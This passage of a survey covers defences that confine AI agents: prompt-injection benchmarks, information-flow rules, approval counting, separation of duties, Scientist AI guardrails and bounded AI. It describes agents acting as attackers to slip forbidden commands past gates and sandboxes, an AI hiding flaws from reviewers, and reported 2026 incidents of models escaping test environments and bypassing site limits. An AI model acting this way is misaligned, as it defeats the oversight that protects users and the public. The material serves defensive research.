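| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
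| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

Adding rules to an ordinary agent halved its average score. FIDES, which also hides untrusted text, recovered some of the loss but still scored 34 points below the unprotected agent. It did worst on travel tasks, where the rules interfered little but GPT-4o had trouble working with hidden values.

FIDES did much better with o1, a stronger OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It solved 68% of the travel tasks and averaged 16 points more than the ordinary agent with rules. How much usefulness an agent loses to this kind of confinement therefore depends partly on the model's skill at working within it. The figures for CaMeL and FIDES don't show which design is better, because a fair comparison would need the same model and the same rules.

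No attack on the benchmark succeeded against FIDES with its rules in place, while 21 succeeded without them. The best rival defence, which has the model discard unnecessary tools before it starts, let 20 through. Against the ordinary agent without rules, 152 succeeded.

Two of the researchers' choices make FIDES's result of zero successful attacks less impressive. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded, but the researchers inspected them and judged that they weren't real breaches. They generally excluded attacks that changed the wording of a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking data, though such changes might matter to a user who relies on a summary. More importantly, they labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company has no such list of attacked fields for its own systems, and the rules offer no protection where it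 wrongly labels a field as trusted.

### Tasks where the plan depends on the text

Some tasks, such as "send my three latest e-mails to Ann", need the same steps whatever the data contains, so an agent can do them without reading the e-mails. If the user asks for a summary of the e-mails, a reader model can write it without changing the plan. But an agent can't plan the steps for "do the tasks due today on my to-do list" until something reads the list.

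Costa and colleagues found that tasks of this last kind make up only 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but 44% in banking and 43% in Slack. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks the payment once the planner has read the file. The rule is meant to do this, because software that tracks only the file's origin can't distinguish a landlord's real request for rent from a forged one.

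A more capable planner can't remove this limit, because the user wants the agent to follow instructions from an untrusted file, and somebody has to decide whether to trust that file. CaMeL is even stricter. Kolluri and colleagues note that its plan can't depend on what the tools return.

Other failures were avoidable. In one Slack task, the planner fetched a list of channels even though the user had already named the right one. The list was untrusted, so the code blocked the next step. GPT-4o also mixed up the names of hidden values.

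One success was more worrying than these failures. In a banking task, the agent was asked to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, and the planner never opened them. Instead, the planner judged a large payment suspicious from the amounts alone and changed the password. This broke no rule, and the benchmark counted the task as solved. In real use, the same agent could overlook a small payment with an obviously fraudulent description.

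### Six ways to limit an agent

Developers can build more limited agents if general-purpose ones are too hard to protect. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. They ask which useful agents people can build today that would resist attack. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

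They propose six patterns, which Willison's 2025 post of the same title summarises with examples:

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses an action but never sees the result | It can send a user to a web page but can't read the page |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | A calendar entry can corrupt the text of an e-mail but can't change the recipient |
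| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and returns a simple answer | Each model answers whether its file is one of this month's invoices |
| Dual LLM | A planner directs a reader and never sees the text | The planner has a summary displayed without reading it |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, and an interpreter tracks the data | CaMeL |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes text that later steps don't need | A car dealer's chatbot turns a question into a database search, then deletes the customer's words before replying |

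None of these makes the content itself reliable. In the invoice example, a forged invoice can still get a "yes" and reach the accounts department. The pattern does prevent one file from changing how the agent treats the others.

The paper applies the patterns to ten applications, including a booking assistant, a medical chatbot and a programming agent. In the safest design for the programming agent, a reader model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, and the agent sees only that list. This removes the explanations and examples, which are often what a programmer most needs.

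Even in that format, a name can read like an instruction, so Willison doubts that the paper's suggested limit of 30 characters is short enough. A 30-character name made of letters, digits and underscores can carry up to about 180 bits, far less than a page of text but much more than a yes-or-no answer.

### Interfaces that return only a listed answer

In October 2026 OpenAI began selling a much narrower interface, the Decisions API. A developer's program sends text, images or structured data to GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. It gets back what the company calls "typed answers" to questions the developer wrote in advance. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the beta version to 6 October and general availability to 22 October.

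There are three kinds of answer, which Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) illustrates with a photograph of a returned product:

- a probability, such as a 0.9 chance that the product has visible damage
- a choice from the developer's list, such as refund, exchange or repair
- a score for how bad the damage is, on a scale the developer defined

The developer's own code determines what happens next. For example, it might send a product for human inspection if the probability of damage is above 0.8. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI Decisions API*, OpenAI advises developers to include an option such as "other" in every list of choices, for cases they didn't foresee. Without one, the model has to pick a wrong answer when none of the options fits.

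Most confinement makes a system slower or more expensive, but the Decisions API has a lower price and a claimed speed advantage. Mynavi News reports that OpenAI claims it answers up to ten times faster than the same model does through its ordinary interface. Both interfaces charge $0.10 per million input tokens, but the ordinary one also charges $0.50 per million output tokens, while output from the Decisions API is free. Using the API to sort 10,000 customer messages of 500 tokens each would cost about 50 cents, plus the cost of the questions.

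OpenAI promotes the product for its speed rather than its security, but it does prevent some attacks. Text hidden in a customer's message can't make the model write an e-mail or call a tool, because the interface doesn't allow those outputs. The hidden text could still change the answer from "repair" to "refund", and the attacker would then get the money if the developer's code pays refunds automatically.

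The total output isn't always narrow either. One request can contain 400 questions, and if each answer is a probability with two decimal places, the answers carry about 2,700 bits, nearly as much as a 200-word reply. They are still much easier to control than such a reply, because each number answers a question the developer chose and the code can handle each number separately.

The Decisions API doesn't suit tasks whose possible answers a developer can't list. A program can use it to decide whether an e-mail needs a reply, but not to write the reply. TecnoAndroid notes that OpenAI's documentation directs developers to other interfaces if they need a custom output format or want the model to call tools.

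There is demand for interfaces like this. Mynavi News reports that a company called TypeSafe released a similar product, Jev, in September, and that Perplexity and Cloudflare offer their own. In the week to 21 October, two Jev models received the most requests of any decision models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenAI's teams also use the Decisions API in products and internal work, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布全面开放决策 API*.

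### Counting how often a person has to approve

For agents that do need tools, the usual protection today is to have a person approve their actions. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant that can read files by itself in the code editor Visual Studio Code but has to ask the user before calling other tools. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's computer-use agent also ask for confirmation before taking consequential actions.

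Kolluri and colleagues write that fixed rules reduce task completion on the AgentDojo benchmark by up to 30%, but they argue that the usual comparison is unfair because the protected agent gets no help from a person, while the unprotected agent acts as if someone had approved everything. They propose two measures that count approvals instead.

The first is the total number of approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes. The other is the share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals each:

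TCR@k = (tasks completed with k approvals or fewer) / (all tasks)

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks an agent completes by itself. If k has no limit, TCR@k is the ordinary completion rate.

The researchers also built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. Its planner receives the rules and the labels, so it can avoid steps that would need approval. The planner can also ask the user to vouch for a text before reading it. Suppose an e-mail lists ten jobs. With FIDES, the user would have to approve each job after the planner had read the e-mail. Prudentia can instead ask the user to vouch for the e-mail once, and then do all ten jobs.

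With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the results on AgentDojo were:

| Agent | Completed with no approval | Total approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asks before every consequential action | 24% | 48 |
| Ordinary agent with information-flow rules | 36% | 32 |
| FIDES | 50% | 19 |
| Prudentia | 59% | About 17 |

The rules let an agent complete more than twice as many tasks without asking for approval as it could if it had to ask about every consequential action. With the o4-mini model, Prudentia needed 19 approvals, roughly one for every four completed tasks, while FIDES needed 37, roughly one for every two. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks overall, 73% compared with 76% for FIDES.

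This answer is convincing for a company that already requires approvals. A user who would have let the agent act freely still loses the blocked tasks, although they were also accepting the risk of attack.

Fewer approvals aren't always safer. When a user vouches for an e-mail containing ten tasks, a single oversight lets all ten go ahead. The tests include no such oversights because the researchers assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. The rules also replace approval only as a defence against attack. A planner that misunderstands an honest request could book the wrong flight without breaking any rule.

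Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15–29% of tests on GitLab and 36–61% on Reddit, depending on the model. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals, took about as many steps and completed at least as many tasks. However, the only legitimate tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post. Neither required the agent to read untrusted text to decide what to do, so WASP doesn't test the kind of task that causes most of the trouble in banking.

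### When the agent itself may be the attacker

CaMeL and FIDES assume that the planner is honest and that attacks come from the text it handles. The first FIDES rule allows any consequential action if the decision used only trusted data. A planner that had learned a harmful aim could order a bank transfer after reading only the user's request, and this rule would allow it. Limits on amounts or recipients could stop some of these transfers, but information-flow labels wouldn't help.

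*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Qishuai Jing, 2026) assumes that the agent is the attacker or that an attacker controls it. The design borrows the accounting principle that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. A planner proposes an action, a gate made of conventional code checks it against written rules, an executor carries out what the gate has passed, and an auditor checks the records later. Each approval works once and only for the exact file that the gate examined, so the agent can't get a harmless file approved and then substitute another.

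Jing, an independent researcher, tested the design on 313 cases that he wrote himself. In 117 of them the agent tried to get a forbidden action past the rules with a command that could actually run:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, out of 117 |
|---|---|
| None | 115 |
| Simple text-matching rules | 51 |
| All four roles | 36 |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 9 |

A sandbox limits which files a program can change, whatever command it uses. It stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the four roles. The sandbox only has to block the result of a forbidden action, without having to recognise the action in its many possible wordings as the gate does.

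The last row comes partly from a model of how the sandbox behaves. Jing also ran attacks against the real sandbox, and 5 of the 66 he could evaluate had some effect, including one he counts as a genuine escape. The overall rate was almost the same as in the model, but the results often differed on individual cases.

The protection blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11%) because the gate and the sandbox permitted changes in different folders. Better configuration might therefore unblock many of these tasks, unlike the banking tasks that FIDES blocks by design.

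Testing also exposed four defects in the protective wrapper that design review had missed. An early version checked the description of an action but not the file that would run, and another accepted the same approval twice. The wrapper had only 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, but engineers have to attack even one that small themselves before they can trust it.

### Current models as their own gatekeepers

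Jing also tested three 2026 models without the protective software. He told each to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then asked it to judge 150 cases five times. Of 59 attempts to get around the rules, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash permitted 56, and GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59.

These figures overstate how permissive the models were. If a model asked for confirmation, Jing counted the action as permitted, reasoning that a compromised agent might approve its own request. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of calls, and a person might have said no. Jing counted confirmations the same way for his own design, so the comparison is fairer than it looks from the raw percentages, although the samples were different.

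The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same case all agreed only 49–71% of the time, depending on the model. The gate always gives the same answer for the same action and rules, and it uses no tokens.

This experiment provides little evidence about how well 2026 models would work inside CaMeL or FIDES. The FIDES and Prudentia results come from older OpenAI models. Newer planners would probably make fewer mistakes with hidden values, just as o1 made fewer than GPT-4o. Someone would still need to decide whether to trust a file before the planner followed its instructions.

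Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI's Agents API has let some developers give that kind of decision to a model. The model approves or denies requests to use tools, based on the conversation and the risk. This saves people from constant interruptions and can handle requests that no written rule covers. But the reviewer is again a language model that reads the conversation, so text planted there might influence the reviewer as well as the agent. Jing's test doesn't measure OpenAI's reviewer, which may be much better than a general model with a short instruction. Developers could still keep fixed rules for actions where a mistake would do the most harm, such as payments to new accounts, and leave the rest to the reviewer.

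## Whether advisers can compete with agents

A security layer limits what an agent can do. A stricter option is to build AI that only informs people and leaves every action to them. Several researchers argue that such AI could still provide much of what people hope to get from agents. Critics reply that agents would be more profitable and more capable, and that people couldn't check the most valuable advice.

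### Karnofsky's tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) proposed "tool" AI. He helped run GiveWell, which recommends charities, and was assessing the institute, which wanted to give a superhuman AI goals in harmony with human ones. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 outstanding experts had checked the argument that the goals were safe, because nobody could test that argument first.

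He took as his model of something better Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Both an agent and a tool first use the data they already have to calculate which action would most increase some quantity, such as the speed of a journey. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and the alternatives.

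In most of the literature, an Oracle is a boxed AI with aims of its own. Karnofsky's tool has no aim that a misleading answer could serve. It might misunderstand a question, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone deliberately.

One objection was that a tool would have to act to collect data. Karnofsky answered that it could work with the data it had, use a few simple actions that its programmers had approved, and explain what further data would be useful. People could then relax their control over each kind of data collection once it proved safe. Another objection was that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power. He replied that such a person would also ignore any theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security against reckless builders.

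His proposal assumes that programmers can separate calculating from acting and explaining, as they can in route-planning software. Language models have no such separation built in. Developers train them on human text and then usually reward answers that people rate highly, which selects answers partly for their effect on the reader. A model's explanation may therefore not be a neutral report of its calculation. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, cites a similar warning from Stuart Armstrong that a summary might leave out the drawback people care about most.

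*Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan a tool can find may be to use the AI itself as an agent. Suppose a manager asks for the cheapest way to answer customers' e-mails. The cheapest way may be to give the AI access to the e-mail account. The manager can refuse, but then has to use a more expensive plan.

### The person as the slowest step

Gwern's economic argument is that a person who has to approve or carry out each action becomes the bottleneck as the AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes an AI an hour, and a person then reviews the result for ten minutes:

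| AI's working time | Total with review | Total without review | Speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.2 times |
| 6 minutes | 16 minutes | 6 minutes | 2.7 times |
| 0.6 minutes | 10.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 18 times |

Human review takes up little of the total time at first, but nearly all of it once the AI is 100 times faster. A company could hire more reviewers and run many jobs at once, so the delay is worst when each job has to wait for the previous one. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where programs compete over tiny fractions of a second.

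Reviews are still worthwhile if they prevent enough expensive mistakes. Suppose one job in 50 contains an error that costs $1,000, and a $10 review catches 80% of errors. The review then prevents an average of $16 in losses per job. If a better model makes an error in only one job in 500, the same review prevents only $1.60 in losses, which is less than it costs, so the company has a financial reason to drop it. This reasoning works for ordinary errors, but it can fail badly if the remaining errors include a rare one that costs far more than $1,000, because a company's records may contain no example of it.

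Chess shows how a person's contribution can shrink. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Players later left most of the play to the programs and chose among their suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare openings. But a chess program has an exact measure of success, which an adviser on hospital policy lacks, so people may remain useful for longer in hospital policy.

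Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 classified 77% of business use through the company's programming interface as automation, in which the customer delegates a task with little back-and-forth, compared with about half of use in its Claude app. The share of business use that involves agents is probably lower than 77%, because automation includes tasks such as translating a document, which change nothing outside the conversation. Still, many customers seem not to want to discuss each step.

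### Does choosing its own data make an AI more capable?

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own computations and data learns more from the same resources. For example, suppose a laboratory knows that a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find the melting point to the nearest degree. Testing random temperatures takes roughly 1,000 measurements, but always testing the middle of the remaining range takes only ten, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. In general, if the allowed error is a fraction ε of the range, choosing well can reduce the number of measurements from about 1/ε to about log₂(1/ε).

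Gwern finds similar gains throughout machine learning. Networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, and which examples to learn from. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent never performs worse than a tool, because it can limit itself to communicating wherever acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it compares only performance, not safety.

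Most of these choices affect nothing outside the computer, so a confined AI can make them too. It can play Go against itself or decide which part of a stored library to read. The melting-point search doesn't need an agent either, because the AI can recommend each temperature for a technician to set. The laboratory still needs only ten measurements, but it has to wait for the technician each time. The technical argument for agents is stronger for skills that require thousands of real attempts, such as gripping objects with a robot arm, unless developers have an accurate simulator.

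Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored about 40% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and about 53% with them. The tools that help on an exam like this mostly search the web and run code. An adviser could get much of the same benefit from a stored copy of the web and an isolated computer, without permission to change anything elsewhere. A live search is riskier because each query sends information out.

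An exam can't measure how much less useful an adviser is when the task requires taking actions. If a model can only recommend changes to a program, a person has to make them, run the tests and report the results. If the repair takes 40 attempts, that person has to do this 40 times.

### Drexler's services and bounded AI

Eric Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes keeping many of the advantages of agents without building one general agent. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz describes Drexler's "AI services" as systems that each deliver a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time. One service might search for candidate drugs and another might predict whether they are toxic. Each could make many choices within its task but would stop when the task ended, and people would decide what to request next. According to Gwern, Drexler expected such narrow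 systems to win economically despite the benefits of agency.

The obvious objection to Drexler's proposal is that somebody can connect the services into an agent. He doesn't dismiss this, and writes in a post quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". His proposal shows that high capability doesn't require a general agent, but it doesn't show that nobody will build one.

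Developers have also moved towards general models that can write code, summarise e-mails and prove theorems. This counts against the idea that each service would have its own narrow AI. But a general model can still provide a narrow service if its interface allows nothing else, as when OpenAI's Decisions API returns only answers from a developer's list. The user then relies on that interface for protection, because the model behind it has many abilities that the task doesn't need.

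Mateusz's "bounded AI" would limit those abilities as well. The aim is a system strong enough in one field to be very useful and too weak in others to cause a catastrophe. For example, a laboratory assistant would need to understand medical papers, search for promising molecules and design tests, but it should not be good at persuading people or copying itself to other computers. A person or a conventional program would check each experiment for safety before it ran, and drugs would still go through full trials. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that a system can be very valuable in one field without general abilities.

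Mateusz's evidence that language models can have uneven abilities is weaker. In a post from early 2025, Mateusz notes that OpenAI's o1 answered doctoral-level questions but couldn't play perfect noughts and crosses. That weakness was accidental, and a safety plan can't depend on it because the next model may not have it. A developer could leave politics and psychology out of the training data for a drug-research model, as Mateusz suggests, but would then have to show that the model hadn't picked up the missing skills some other way.

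For some jobs, the useful and dangerous abilities are nearly the same. Mateusz's list of forbidden abilities for a programming agent includes deliberately adding security holes. A programmer who can recognise and repair a security hole generally knows how to create one, so removing that ability would probably make the agent worse at writing secure software. Mateusz calls fields like this "high-risk" and accepts that they are common. He also rules out handing over AI safety research as a whole, because people don't understand the field well enough to set reliable limits. An AI might still do parts of it that people can check.

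Mateusz also describes a stranger proposal that limits a scientist AI through its language. Developers would translate all of its training texts into Sumerian. A less capable AI would translate its answers into English, but only if they were about medical research. If the scientist AI escaped, it would struggle to manipulate people in a language almost nobody reads. However, the translator would still pass on a recipe for a dangerous drug, because it would count as medical research.

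### Training a Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with a question-answering machine that uses those theories to estimate probabilities. They argue that its predictions could help people choose experiments, so science wouldn't need AI agents to choose them.

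Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how developers would train the part that makes predictions:

1. Software rewrites each source so that claims are distinct from facts. A verified measurement can count as a fact. A website's statement that a drug works becomes "this website claimed on this date that the drug works".
2. A network learns to estimate how likely any statement is, given others. When it explains why somebody made a claim, one of the possible explanations it must consider is that the claim is true.
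3. Developers judge the network only by how well it explains a fixed set of data and how consistent its probabilities are. They never reward it for what happens after people read its answers.

An ordinary language model learns what people tend to write about the drug. The Scientist AI should estimate whether the drug works, given that people wrote those things. Suppose that 20% of such drugs work, and that websites praise 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. After one favourable website, the probability that the drug works is:

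(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%

The claim is only weak evidence. If the favourable result came from a trial that wrongly approves only 5% of useless drugs, the same calculation would give 82%. The network can't do this calculation exactly for every statement about the world, so training pushes it towards the answers the calculation would give.

The rule against rewarding consequences serves a similar purpose to the unread answers in the counterfactual Oracle. If a forecast of a bank failure would cause the failure, the network can predict that effect, but training doesn't reward it for causing the failure. Developers can add the outcome to the data for a later network, but they can't use it to choose between versions of the current one.

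### The guardrail and its limits

Bengio and his co-authors also want to use the Scientist AI to check other AIs. An agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause a harm people had specified, and conventional code would block the action if that probability was too high. This would weaken Gwern's economic argument, because the agent would still act and the check would take one more computation instead of ten minutes of a person's time.

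The same kind of check applies to the Scientist AI's own answers. Bengio and colleagues measure the added risk from releasing an answer like this:

added risk = logit(probability of harm if released) − logit(probability of harm if withheld)

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and the code counts a negative result as zero. If releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the added risk is about 0.69. If it raises the probability from 40% to 41%, the added risk is about 0.04. With a limit of 0.5, the code would block the first answer and release the second, although the second adds ten times as many percentage points to the probability of harm. For situations that are already dangerous, designers would need a much lower limit or another rule.

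Small increases can also add up. If 100 answers each added 0.04 to the log-odds of harm, they could multiply the odds by about 55. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole series of answers, but do not specify how to divide it among them. The rule also counts withholding an answer as safe, which may be wrong when a doctor needs one in an emergency.

Their central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would exceed the overall limit even with the guardrail in place:

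chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised, untrained networks were sorted into groups with similar scores on the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

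The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that C and R are small is harder. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training never rewards harmful consequences, and that R should be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

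They say this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The mistakes could easily have a common cause. If one network in a million wrongly treats emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless, that single error could cause all 10,000 misjudgements, and R would be at least one in a million, however many messages the harm required. Bengio and colleagues' safety claim covers honest mistakes only if they are coordinated, but uncoordinated ones could harm a user just as much.

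Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, published this safety case in July 2026. The result is theoretical, and the paper leaves experiments to future work. It lists what the software that separates claims from facts must do but gives no finished method. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate the system's main parts at scale. The announcement describes support for research, so it is not evidence that a Scientist AI can match a leading language model.

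LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of the predictor's answers if the assumptions hold, but it doesn't mean the predictor would be as useful as an agent. LawZero is itself working on agents built on the predictor, and the safety case doesn't cover those agents.

### Misuse of an honest adviser

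Even a perfectly honest predictor can become part of an agent, as Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2025 proposal. Somebody asks it what to do next to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, feeds back the result and asks again. A short program could run this loop without a person. The predictor would have no goals, but the whole system would pursue the user's goal. Bengio and colleagues therefore also want security, laws and technical guardrails around the predictor.

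Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) show in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* that advice can be hard to restrict to people with good intentions. In one of their games, a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for treasure, and share it if both choose correctly. Without advice, each gets half the treasure on average. If an AI tells only the defender where to look, the defender's average rises to three-quarters. If both can read the advice, both choose correctly and the defender's average falls back to half.

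They also prove a more general result for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If public advice always lets the defender find the best strategy, an attacker with at least as much computing ability can use it to find the best reply. This matters for computer security, where a list of weaknesses helps both the people repairing a system and those attacking it. It matters less for most other advice, since a cure for one patient doesn't usually harm another. Partial advice can sometimes help only the defender, and an adviser that knows who is asking can avoid the problem.

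### Can people check advice that would change the world?

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI and simple enough for people to check before they use it. He had in mind a single step that would stop anyone from building a hostile superintelligence. The step's effects would depend on complicated facts about the world that the AI understood and its readers didn't, so they couldn't tell from reading the plan whether it was safe.

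*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a confined AI that may talk only to a woman named Alice, who is supposed to build new technology from its instructions. If no human could have invented the technology, Alice will have to do many things she doesn't understand. The AI then acts in the world through her, even if it never persuades her to break a rule.

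Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought Yudkowsky's claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in nearly every field of research it is much easier to check work than to produce it. He also rejected the idea of a single decisive output, and expected AI to learn on small tasks with quick feedback and then contribute to large projects alongside people. People could evaluate a proposed experiment, a piece of code or an argument separately, without judging a complete plan for the future.

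The disagreement depends partly on whether small contributions are enough. Hundreds of modest advances in safety research and computer security could each go through ordinary review, but if people need one overwhelming invention before a rival builds a dangerous AI, they may have no time to examine it. Christiano's view fits the history of technology better, but with superintelligence, people might not have the years that such a process usually takes.

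Whether advisers can compete also depends on whether people can still check advice easily when its author may be trying to deceive them. A machine-checked proof is still easy to verify, provided that people have stated the right theorem. A drug trial can reveal an effect that nobody understands, but a two-year trial would miss harm that appears after ten years. For advice about running a country, people may have neither a proof nor a trial. Christiano's general rule is therefore convincing for some kinds of research and doubtful for others.

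Finally, reviewing research in pieces works much better if reviewers stop the whole project when they find one deliberate flaw than if they correct each flaw and carry on. Suppose an AI writes many parts of a large project, and reviewers have an independent 95% chance of catching each deliberate flaw. If the AI hides flaws in 50 parts, there is a 92% chance that at least one gets through. But the reviewers will almost certainly catch many others, so the deception will probably fail if they stop the project at the first one. An AI that hides only one flaw has a 5% chance of success.

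Even this calculation assumes that at least one part of a harmful project is flawed. But parts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, like the two halves of a message from a pair of Oracles. Somebody therefore has to check the combination too, and Yudkowsky's objection applies most strongly to that check.

OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts offer some evidence for both views, since one error was found within a day but some of the most important proofs took experts well over a month to check. The errors were presumably accidental, and the delay did little harm because nobody had to act on the theorems. A company waiting to use a new drug or weapon would be under far more pressure to skip the review.

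### Would owners release a confined AI voluntarily?

An AI may never need to escape if its owner can make more money by letting it out. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that companies will connect AI to e-mail, private files and the web because this is profitable, and that a company that refused would lose to a more reckless one. Its *Aren't AIs just tools?* adds that users want agents. The owner in this case is an ordinary company giving its customers what they ask for, unlike the reckless builder whom Karnofsky wanted to stop with better security.

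A sensible company might release an AI even when the release does more harm than good overall. Suppose confinement costs the company $50 million a year, and release brings a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, twice what release would save. But if the company is worth $20 billion and can't lose more than that, its own expected loss is only $20 million a year. Releasing the AI would therefore leave it $30 million a year better off on average, while other people bore most of the risk.

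The company would keep the AI confined if it had to insure against the full damage, if the law required confinement, or if confinement cost less than $20 million. OpenAI's Decisions API shows that a narrow interface can even be cheaper than an ordinary one. The argument is therefore strongest where confinement makes a product much slower or less capable, such as when a person has to approve every step of a long programming task.

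Companies do sometimes accept the drawbacks of safety measures. OpenAI paused some training in 2026, but only after its models had broken out of a test environment. A company that has never had an accident has less reason to confine its systems, and confinement looks wasteful when a system has worked well for a long time.

Release can also happen gradually. A company might first let an AI send routine e-mails without approval, then let it make small payments, and then have another model approve the larger ones, as OpenAI's Agents API already allows. Each change may be reasonable given the system's record, and nobody has to decide to release the AI. If the rule only requires a person to approve the AI's recommendations, a company can comply by adding an "approve all" button.

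The argument gives good reason to expect that owners will face pressure to release their systems from confinement, but it doesn't show that every owner will give in. If customers can't tell a safe system from one that has avoided accidents by luck, a company that pays for confinement gets little credit for it. Outside inspections could help by allowing an insurer or a hospital to require confinement before paying for the AI.

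## Frontier laboratories cut training and testing off from the internet

In October 2026, two leading AI developers cut off internet access for models they were still training or testing, despite strong commercial reasons to connect their products to the internet. On 9 October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until Anthropic establishes that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, this broadened an existing cut-off.

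On 23 October OpenAI announced that it trains its frontier models, the most capable ones it is developing, without internet access. It had already moved these models into an offline environment by 20 September, when one of them escaped. The company then stopped training and testing its frontier models for 11 days, strengthened the isolation and resumed on 1 October.

Models from both companies had reached outside systems during training or tests. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's later tests still found weaknesses in the isolation.

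Anthropic considers the cases it reported in October to have had minimal real-world impact. But it didn't discover an incident that happened on 18 July until 28 September, and the affected Philadelphia Police Department called the delay unacceptable. A model could repeat a mistake many times in the ten weeks a company can take to notice it. Cutting off internet access protects outsiders while the company improves its monitoring.

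### OpenAI's offline copy of the web

OpenAI replaced the live web with a large collection of stored and indexed pages. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that models still have web browsers, programming environments and tools for operating a computer, but these run without a connection to the live internet. Agents can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has approved. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* adds that the models train on simulated versions of the internet as well as stored copies.

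Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which could output only five advisories, a model inside OpenAI's environment can write any text or program. The developers don't have to approve each output because the boundary surrounds everything the model can affect, but they must make sure that nothing gets through it.

A training task in such an environment might work like this:

1. The model has to find out which of two museums closes later on Sundays.
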